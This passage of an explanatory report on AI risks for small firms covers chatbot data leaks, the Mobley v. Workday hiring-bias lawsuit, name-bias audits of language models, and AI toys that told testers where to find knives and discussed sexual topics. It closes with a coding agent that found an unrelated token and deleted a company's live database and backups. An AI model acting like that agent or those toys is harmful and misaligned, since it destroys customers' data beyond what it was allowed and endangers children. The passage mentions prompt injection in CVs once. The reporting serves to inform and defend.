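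Finally, a court can stop the supplier from deleting data. During The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to keep chats that users had deleted. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, writes in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans and Team, the business plan for smaller firms, but not the more expensive Enterprise plan. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI was still storing some data from April to September, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It said that it had not given this data to the newspaper and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

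### Terms for personal and business accounts

The risk that a provider will train its models on uploaded records depends on the type of account, as does how long the provider keeps them. The table shows the terms for ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The main sources are OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*

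| Account | Does the supplier train on chats? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user switches this off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business | Not by default | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | The firm can set a period of 90 days or more |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
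| Claude for Work | The firm's contract governs this | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |

Both companies may keep chats longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automatic checks flag them as breaking its rules, including chats on business accounts. If someone who has opted out of training clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in ChatGPT, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training.

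A small firm can easily misread the difference between ChatGPT Plus and Business. If an owner buys Plus for five employees, OpenAI can still train on their chats by default, as it can on the free plan. Each employee has to switch that setting off, and the owner has no central way to check that they have.

ChatGPT Business removes that problem and limits shared links to members of the firm's workspace. However, the owner cannot automatically see employees' chats, export the firm's data or switch off shared links, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. An owner who suspects that someone has uploaded the customer list may therefore have to ask that person for the file, as the New South Wales agency did. When an employee leaves, OpenAI keeps that person's chats and files indefinitely (OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*).

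### How often staff do this

*Startups Don't Trust AI, Yet Half are Leaking Sensitive Data* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of more than 400 founders, owners and senior executives of British startups. Half of the founders said they had shared sensitive company information with a public AI tool in the previous 30 days. Among those who used AI, 90 per cent worried that their private information might be used to train somebody else's model.

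The website Startups.co.uk ran the survey with Sage, which sells accounting software to small businesses and may gain from distrust of public chatbots. "Sensitive" could mean anything from a draft price list to a medical record, and founders may share more freely than employees because the information is theirs. O'Sullivan also writes that nobody can delete information once it is in a public model. That may be true of a trained model, but OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

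Breach reports are firmer evidence than surveys because they describe events that happened, but they don't show what share of staff upload personal data to chatbots. The Dutch data protection authority noticed an increase in reports of breaches involving chatbots, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. More recently, the city of Eindhoven reported that employees had uploaded personal data about citizens and colleagues to public AI tools (Westhoeve, 2026, in *AI in the Workplace*). The true number of uploads is probably much higher than the number of reports, because an organisation can only report uploads it knows about, and employees on personal accounts leave few traces at work.

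### Bans and approved tools

The simplest response is to ban public chatbots. Both New South Wales and the Dutch practice had rules against such uploads, but the uploads happened anyway. This is weaker evidence against bans than it may seem, because breach reports leave out the employees who obey them. Even if a ban stopped nine uploads out of ten, the reports could include only the one it missed.

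The better argument against relying on a ban is that it addresses only part of why people upload data. Westhoeve attributes the Eindhoven leak to ignorance and convenience, not malice. A rule can correct ignorance if the firm explains it, but an employee with 12,000 rows to sort by Friday would still find it convenient to upload them. Pinsent Masons point out that many businesses have no such rule.

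A firm can enforce a ban with software that blocks AI websites or stops uploads to them. The New South Wales agency introduced such controls after the breach. They should prevent most careless uploads from office computers, but they don't stop an employee from emailing the file home or photographing the screen.

An approved business account gives the employee a legitimate way to do the work. The evidence for it comes mainly from the suppliers' terms, which exclude training on the firm's data by default and, with ChatGPT Business, keep shared links inside the firm. This evidence doesn't show that staff stop using personal accounts once they have an approved one. None of these sources compares leaks at firms that ban chatbots with leaks at firms that provide them.

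The Dutch data protection authority treats uploading personal data against the employer's rules as a data breach. If the employer allows the upload, there is no breach, but the use is often still illegal. Buying a subscription therefore doesn't by itself make it lawful for a doctor's practice to upload personal data.

For most small firms, the sensible choice is probably an approved business account and a short list of data that staff may not enter, such as health records, passwords and identity documents. The Australian guidance recommends such a list and advises firms to remove or change personal details before using an AI tool. If the bicycle shop wants to sort 300 complaints by topic, an employee can delete the columns with names, addresses and phone numbers and keep the order number as the only identifier, so the shop can match the results to its customers. Someone still has to read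 the complaints, because customers write things like "I live above the bakery and my wife is in a wheelchair". The case notes in the New South Wales spreadsheet would have had the same problem.

### What a penetration test would miss and what would help

The New South Wales agency said after the breach that its internal security systems "remain secure", and a penetration test could well have confirmed this. The contractor had permission to open the records, could download them from Salesforce, and could reach ChatGPT from the browser. A written policy prohibited the upload, but no technical control blocked it.

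Some testers check what data an ordinary employee could take out of the firm through their account. If that were in her scope, a tester at the bicycle shop could report that the bookkeeper's login can export every customer record and that nothing stops a large file from going to an unknown website. She still could not predict whether the bookkeeper would upload the file.

Several ordinary security measures would have helped. The most useful is to limit who can export data in bulk, since few people need the whole customer list in a spreadsheet. The New South Wales agency has since restricted downloads from Salesforce and from SmartyGrants, its grants software. A small firm can often do this in its customer database's permission settings at no extra cost. Deleting old records also helps, because nobody can upload a file the firm no longer has. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage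 2025* recommends collecting less data and respecting retention limits, so that a breach does less damage.

Contractors need to be told the same rules as employees before they receive a login. The state's Privacy Commissioner, Sonia Minutillo, stressed that agencies are responsible for ensuring contractors follow the guidelines on AI (Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025)). Access should end on the day the contract does, though this won't remove anything from the contractor's personal accounts.

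A log of exports would have shortened the seven months. If the database logs who downloaded which records and when, the firm can work out whose data was in the file without relying on the person who uploaded it. Without a log, the owner should ask that person to save a copy of the file and the conversation before deleting anything, so the firm can see which customers to warn. The person can then delete the chat, any file saved separately in ChatGPT and any shared link, and switch off training on the account.

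## Bias in hiring software bought from a supplier

Hiring software can treat applicants unfairly even when everyone at the firm follows the rules, unlike the New South Wales case, in which a contractor broke a written rule. The applicants it rejects rarely learn why.

Derek Mobley believes that biased hiring software rejected him. He is Black, over forty, and has anxiety and depression. His CV lists a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use recruiting software from the American supplier Workday, and he alleges that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

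*Mobley v. Workday* is still before a federal court in California, which has not decided whether the software discriminates. Many of Workday's customers are very large companies, but a firm with thirty staff may buy a similar product. The court's main ruling so far depends on which decisions an employer hands over to the software.

### The supplier as the employer's agent

US federal law prohibits discrimination by employers, and the main statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Workday argued that the statutes did not apply to it because it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). She reasoned that an employer cannot escape the law by giving its hiring decisions to someone else. An outside company that takes over a task employers traditionally do, such as rejecting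 applicants, can therefore be liable as the employer's agent, whether people or software do the rejecting.

Many software suppliers would not count as agents. Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts people by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet program's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in the decision. By contrast, Mobley says Workday's tools recommend some applicants and reject others.

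Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a supplier whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employer would fail unless the employer knew about the screening. Lin wrote that if the supplier were not liable either, it appeared that nobody would be.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself, and his claim that it meant to discriminate, because he gave no facts to show intent. His remaining claim was disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. An applicant making this claim has to show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity. At this early stage Lin had to treat Mobley's allegations as true, so she decided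 only that they were plausible.

### The case since 2024

In a second order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday objected that its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's description of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought a "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend someone, but did not set a cutoff.

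In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees against disparate impact, HR Dive (2026) reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so the ruling may not survive an appeal. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June, she had also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

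In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools put any group at a disadvantage, or that Workday acted as its customers' agent.

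### Workday's reply

Workday told HR Dive that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or recognise traits such as race, age or disability. In its November filings, which Bot Mutiny summarised, it calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. It says each customer chooses whether to switch the features on, and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them.

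It also compares two groups of employers in the plaintiffs' declarations. Applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If applicants do equally badly where the features are off, something else is probably responsible. But these applicants joined the lawsuit because they kept failing to get jobs, so their declarations cannot show whether the features change the rejection rate.

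Mobley's own record is also hard to interpret. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who applied for 100 jobs would expect seven or eight offers, and getting none would be very unusual. But applicants' chances vary widely, and people who apply for 100 jobs tend to be the ones who get few offers. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person read the application, though a simple rule about a required qualification could have produced it as easily as AI.

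### Which employers the law covers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against race and sex discrimination at work, applies to employers with at least 15 employees. The disability discrimination law has the same threshold, and the age discrimination law applies from 20 employees. A firm meets a threshold if it had that many employees on every working day in at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year. A firm with 17 employees must therefore obey Title VII and the disability law but not the age law, and none of the three applies to the ten-person bicycle shop.

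The statutes cover an agent only if it acts for an employer of the required size, so an applicant rejected by the shop's software may have no federal claim against the supplier either. State law can still apply. California's, for example, covers employers with five or more staff.

An employer above the threshold does not transfer its liability to the supplier by buying the software. Under Lin's reasoning the supplier can be liable as well, and Mobley could have sued the employers. An owner should check who pays under the contract if an applicant sues, because the firm may have to cover its own costs or even the supplier's.

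In April 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, to stop using the theory of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not change the statutes, and applicants can still sue, as Mobley's case shows.

### How bias enters

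Suppose a chain of bicycle shops with 60 staff trains a program on ten years of its own hiring decisions. The program learns what distinguishes the applicants whom managers invited to an interview from the rest. If the managers preferred men, favoring men makes the program's predictions more accurate, so it will learn to do so even if nobody intended it. Mobley's complaint cites a hiring tool, since abandoned by Amazon, that had disadvantaged women. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools also learn from employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes.

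Hiring software can still be biased after race, sex and age are deleted from its data, because other details can stand in for them. Attending Morehouse College suggests that an applicant is a Black man, and Mobley's graduation year, 1995, suggests that he is over forty. A postcode can indicate race. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that medical leave and gaps in employment can reveal an illness. Workday's statement about its training may be entirely accurate, but a program can still disadvantage people who have been ill, without identifying them, by marking down everyone with a long career break.

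Some stand-ins also have a legitimate use. Years of experience rise with age, but a shop has good reason to ask a mechanic about experience. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also warns that AI can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain.

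A language model can be biased even if it has no record of the firm's past decisions. An owner may paste CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five. The model has learned from text in which some names appear more often than others alongside certain jobs and descriptions. Developers then train it further to behave acceptably, which can weaken or reverse these associations.

### Fourteen language models and one changed name

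Economists test employers for bias by sending out invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, applicants with typically White names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan applied the method to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

They took about 6,000 real American postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Each model had to say "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a phone interview. A second test, with 13 of the models, compared 48,048 pairs of men and women.

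The table shows whom some of the models favoured, and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | White names, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black names, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Black names, 0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

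A gap of 2.12 points means that in 1,000 pairs the model invited about 21 more candidates with White names than with Black names. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. The two smallest gaps in the table, 0.18 and 0.37 points, could be due to chance after allowing for the number of models tested.

These gaps are similar in size to those found in human hiring. A more recent field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names. A gap in either direction is bias, because the two candidates were otherwise identical.

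Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and has since brought them closer to it. OpenAI's models fit that account. They favored White names in 2023, slightly favored Black names in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. But only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that models differ from one another.

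The measured bias also depends on how researchers run the test. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt and demanded a one-word answer. An earlier study by Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or sex, though its CVs differed in more than the name. According to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit's design affects the results about as much as demographic bias does. A hiring product also adds its own instructions and scoring to the underlying model, so an owner who knows which model it uses still does not know how biased the product is.

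### Why forty applicants are too few

Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply to the chain of bicycle shops, and its software advances 10 of the men and 6 of the women. The women's rate is 30 per cent and the men's is 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.6. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact, so the software appears to fail by a wide margin.

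But chance could easily produce this result. If 16 of the 40 applicants were chosen at random, without regard to sex, the split between men and women would be at least as uneven as 10 to 6, in either direction, about a third of the time. Fisher's exact test calculates this probability, called the p-value, as 0.33. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

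The p-value falls quickly as the groups grow, even though the rates stay the same.

| Applicants in each group | Men who advance | Women who advance | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 25 | 15 | 0.6 | about 0.07 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | about 0.006 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 | far below 0.000001 |

With 20 people in each group, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.27 to 1.34, so the women's true chance of advancing might be anywhere from about a quarter of the men's to a third higher. A reassuring result would be equally weak evidence. If 10 men and 8 women advanced, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 and would meet the guideline, but the software could still be badly biased.

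The chain would need roughly 100 male and 100 female applicants to have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as that between 50 and 30 per cent. At 40 applicants a year, that would take five years, and the supplier would probably change the software before then. Detecting a gap of two percentage points, like GPT-3.5-turbo's, would take several thousand applicants in each group.

Invented candidates can replace the missing real ones, but the owner would need a great many of them too. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in only 5.8 per cent of pairs, so an owner who tried twenty pairs would see about one difference, and it could favour either candidate.

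The 1978 guidelines urge caution with small numbers. The EEOC sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even if they are rescinded, results from only forty applicants will still need to be read with caution.

### Why a penetration test finds nothing

A penetration tester can check whether one applicant can open another's CV, whether an uploaded file can run code, and whether a former employee's login still works. If the firm has included prompt injection in the scope, the tester can also hide an instruction in a CV to recommend the candidate. Each of these problems involves someone doing something the firm has not allowed, but scoring can be biased even when applicants send honest CVs, the software compares them with the posting as its makers intended, and the recruiter only reads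 the scores.

The tester proved the flaw in the bicycle shop's website with a single request, which opened another customer's invoice. She would also need a different kind of evidence to prove bias, because bias is a difference between groups and one rejected CV shows almost nothing about it. To measure it, she would need many applicants and a record of their sex, race and age, which the firm may never have collected. She would usually have no permission to experiment on the supplier's servers either.

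### Figures to request from the supplier

A supplier sees far more applicants than any small customer does, so the customer largely depends on the supplier's figures to check for bias. An owner can ask for figures that cover jobs like the firm's own and the current version of the software, and that show how many people in each group the supplier analysed and what share of them scored well. The owner should also ask who did the analysis and who chose the data.

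Suppliers with customers in New York City may already have such figures, because a city law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites a published audit summary from the supplier Eightfold. The audits must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. A supplier's average can hide a problem at one customer, since customers often set up the software differently.

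Even a very large supplier may lack the data needed to test for bias. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from the company contains no ages. Workday handles hundreds of millions of applications a year, but nobody can compare older and younger applicants without at least an estimate of their ages. Graduation dates can provide one. In an earlier age discrimination case against Google, a court told the two sides to work out how to use graduation dates to estimate age.

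An owner with only forty applications may do better to switch off the scores. Reading every CV for five minutes takes less than three and a half hours. People are biased too, as the callback experiments showed, but the owner can decide beforehand what the job requires, judge everyone by the same criteria and write down the reason for each rejection.

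## A talking toy that gave children unsafe answers

One answer can be enough to show that a product is unsafe, unlike one rejected CV, which is almost no evidence of bias. In 2025, testers asked Kumma, a talking teddy bear, where to find knives in the house. It suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block on the countertop, and told them to ask an adult for help. FoloToy, a small toymaker in Singapore, sold the bear online for $99.

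### What the testers asked

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), adult testers from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four toys with built-in chatbots and asked about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, first early in a conversation and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. Kumma had no age setting, but the testers set the user's age to five on the two working toys that had one.

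| Toy | Price and stated age | Dangerous objects | Adult topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear | $99, no age given | Told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed many sexual topics in detail |
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot | $99, ages 3–12 | Told testers where to find plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
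| Miko 3, a small robot | $199, ages 5–10 | Told testers where to find plastic bags and matches | Forgot earlier messages after a few prompts at most |
| Robot MINI | $97, no age given | Could not stay online long enough to test | Could not stay online long enough to test |

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but the owner could choose another model on a web page. When the testers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained in four steps how to light a match and added a reminder never to play with matches alone.

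In short conversations, Kumma usually gave a little information about an adult topic and then changed the subject. It was much less careful in longer ones. One tester talked about a children's cartoon and ideas for a date, and then mentioned a sexual term. Kumma explained the term, listed examples and asked which the user would find most fun. In other conversations, it described sexual practices in detail and raised some that the tester had not mentioned.

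Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would probably not ask such questions, and the tester was persistent in the most explicit conversation. These exchanges show what the bear could say, but they are weak evidence of what children heard. The answer about knives is more worrying because a five-year-old could easily ask the same question. The toys also answered the same question differently at different times, so one good answer would have been little evidence that a toy was safe.

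### Off sale and back again

The report came out on 13 November 2025. Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", as Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* reports.

Kumma was back on sale within weeks. The news agency AFP found it on FoloToy's website, now using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. PIRG tested the bear again in December and found that it no longer taught children to light matches or discussed the sexual topics, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy had changed its chatbot supplier and made other changes after its audit, so it is hard to tell which improved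 the bear's answers.

The suspension is also a warning to small firms, because FoloToy's main product depended on a supplier that could withdraw the model at short notice. But FoloToy quickly found a replacement, so OpenAI's decision did little to keep the bear off the market.

PIRG tested seven toys for its next report, in November 2026. This time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' safeguards weakened as the conversations went on.

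Alilo's bunny had failed PIRG's tests in 2025, and its maker had also promised a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, FoloToy's bear passed but Alilo's bunny failed again, so a company's promise of a review is poor evidence that it has fixed the problem.

### Why the model's safety training was not enough

A toymaker can rent a model instead of training one. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG's researchers built their own teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and that the major AI companies required only an email address and a credit card. A product built this way can have several layers of protection, and each can let an unsafe answer through.

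| Layer | Purpose | Why it can fail in a toy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's safety training | To make the model refuse requests for serious harm, such as help with building a weapon | Many answers that are harmless for an adult are dangerous for a small child |
| The system prompt | To set the toy's character and the topics it should avoid | The maker may describe the character well and forget a topic |
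| Filters on messages and answers | To block hateful, violent or sexual text | A filter for adults has no reason to block the words "kitchen drawer" |
| The supplier's rules and monitoring | To stop developers from misusing the model | The supplier may act only after someone complains |

Kumma's answer about where to find knives would be fine for an adult. OpenAI told PIRG that it does not allow anyone under 13 to use its models, but it let other companies put them in toys on condition that those companies "keep minors safe". OpenAI also offers developers tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not determine whether toymakers had to use them. FoloToy therefore had to do much of the work of making the model suitable for a five-year-old.

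Telling the model that it is talking to a child may not stop it from giving unsafe answers. In the match instructions, Kumma called the user "little buddy" and compared striking a match to strumming a tiny guitar. The model was clearly writing for a small child, but it still gave the steps. A persona prompt, the part of the system prompt that gives the toy its character, can easily change the style of an answer without changing its content.

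Prompting the model to be a warm friend who keeps the conversation going can also make matters worse, because the model may then follow up on whatever the user mentions. Kumma introduced itself as the user's "best AI friend" and regularly asked follow-up questions, including the one about sexual preferences. Miko 3 often replied that a grown-up could explain better, which was safer.

#### Why long conversations weaken safeguards

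OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Murray and colleagues add that safeguards fail especially often when the user approaches a topic gradually.

The growing context is probably part of the explanation. If a toy's system prompt is 300 words long, it makes up three quarters of the context after 100 words of conversation, but about 5 per cent after an hour and 6,000 words. These percentages are only a rough guide to the prompt's influence, because models learn to give it priority.

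The toy's earlier answers also become part of the context, where they serve as examples of how the bear talks. Once it has answered one slightly unsuitable question, a slightly worse answer to the next one fits the pattern. The model can then answer a request it would have refused in the first minute, because the new answer differs only slightly from the previous one.

This is not inevitable, since Curio's rocket kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3 avoided most of the problem because it did not retain what was said. When a tester told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what it was, the toy could not answer. A small maker could copy this cheaply by clearing the conversation every few minutes, though children might find such a toy dull. Clearing the conversation would not have prevented the answer about knives, which did not require a long conversation.

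Firms that don't sell toys can have the same problem. A customer might ask the bicycle shop's chatbot whether he can ride home on a cracked fork, and a model trained to be helpful might explain how to tape it up. General safety training is unlikely to prevent that answer. The shop has to tell the chatbot to send such questions to the workshop, and then check that it does.

### Bondu's open web console

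Bondu, another maker of AI plush toys, lets parents read their children's conversations with the toy. In January 2026, two security researchers logged in to a Bondu web console with an ordinary Google account and found they could read about 50,000 private chats, according to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026). HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the console also exposed children's names, birth dates and family details.

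Bondu took the console down and relaunched it the next day with authentication, according to Briefly's *Sen. Maggie Hassan presses AI toy company on child data privacy*. The company says it found no sign of misuse by anyone except the researchers. The 50,000 figure is the number of chats, not children. In a letter to Bondu on 3 February, US senator Maggie Hassan (2026) asked how many children the flaw had affected and whether the company had warned its customers.

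This is an access-control fault, like the one on the bicycle shop's invoice page. Penetration testers routinely try an account with no special rights, so they would probably have found the fault quickly if Bondu had included the console in the test.

Kumma could have passed all of the same tester's checks and still told a child where the knives were. She would have checked whether a stranger could connect to the bear's hotspot, listen through its microphone or open stored recordings. Someone who talked to Bondu's toy for a week and heard only suitable answers would have learned nothing about the console. Malwarebytes notes that Bondu's statement on safety described 18 months of work on the toy's "safety and behavior systems" but did not mention security or privacy.

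Careless firms may well fail both kinds of test, and some faults don't fit neatly into either. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a robotic pet from Ropet unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even with a "Minor Mode" on that should have prevented new photos. No attacker had broken in, and the problem was not something the toy said. To find it, someone had to use the toy with the setting on and look at what it recorded.

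### Retailers and the toy industry

In the United States, shops acted before the new state laws took effect. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had criticised in November 2026. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon then removed many more of these toys and now requires brands to get approval before listing one. Walmart says that it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. According to the campaign group Fairplay, eBay had not followed Amazon when Giella's article appeared.

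Fairplay says the brands Amazon removed include Curio and Miko. Both companies' toys answered more cautiously than Kumma in the 2025 tests, and Miko says its robot had the most consistent safeguards in PIRG's 2026 report. A small maker with good test results could therefore still suddenly lose its largest sales channel. Rachel Franz of Fairplay has asked Amazon to make its approval process transparent, which would also help makers learn what they have to prove.

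The Toy Association, which represents about 850 manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and wants the risks studied instead, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

### What the law requires of a small maker

American toy safety rules deal mainly with physical dangers. For example, a children's toy may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, and the law restricts eight phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. A talking bear can meet these limits and still give a child unsafe answers. California and New York responded in 2026 with temporary bans.

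| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Lasts | Until 1 January 2031 | Five years |
| Covers toys for | Children under 16 | Children aged 12 and under |
| Possible cost of a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

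The California penalties come from a California State Assembly analysis, and the New York figure comes from *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026).

The California law, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces, has no exemption for small firms. It bans toys that contain a "companion chatbot", meaning one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Kumma would probably qualify because it offers friendship. Leaving the age off the box may not exempt a toy, because the law covers any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. The law also applies to sellers, so a gift shop in Los Angeles would not be allowed to sell any such bears it still had in stock on 1 January.

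Neither ban sets a safety test that a maker could pass to sell its toy. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the bill applies whatever safeguards the manufacturer adds, which discourages work on safer toys. Kumma's improvement gives this objection some support, since the bear passed PIRG's latest test and still faces the same ban as the bunny that failed twice. The case for a ban is that there is no agreement yet on what test would be sufficient. New York's bill, as the state senate passed it, requires a group of state agencies to study the risks during the five-year moratorium, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*.

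Lawmakers elsewhere have made less progress. A member of Congress has introduced a federal bill and a Maryland bill has failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. In most states, a retailer is therefore more likely than a regulator to require a small maker to prove that its toy gives safe answers.

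## A coding agent that deleted a small company's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of a small company called PocketOS. Car-rental firms use its software for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. A coding agent runs commands itself, so a mistaken command can take effect before anyone reads it, whereas Kumma could only talk and its answers did no harm until a child acted on them.

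### One request to the hosting company

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts software and databases for developers. It was using Cursor, the programming assistant whose support chatbot had invented a login rule a year earlier, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The fullest description comes from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he wrote about 30 hours later. In his account, it happened like this:

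1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had were not the ones the system expected.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage.
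5. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on, and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

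On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still charging them.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The lasting damage was much smaller than the first headlines suggested, though three days without current records is serious for a car rental firm.

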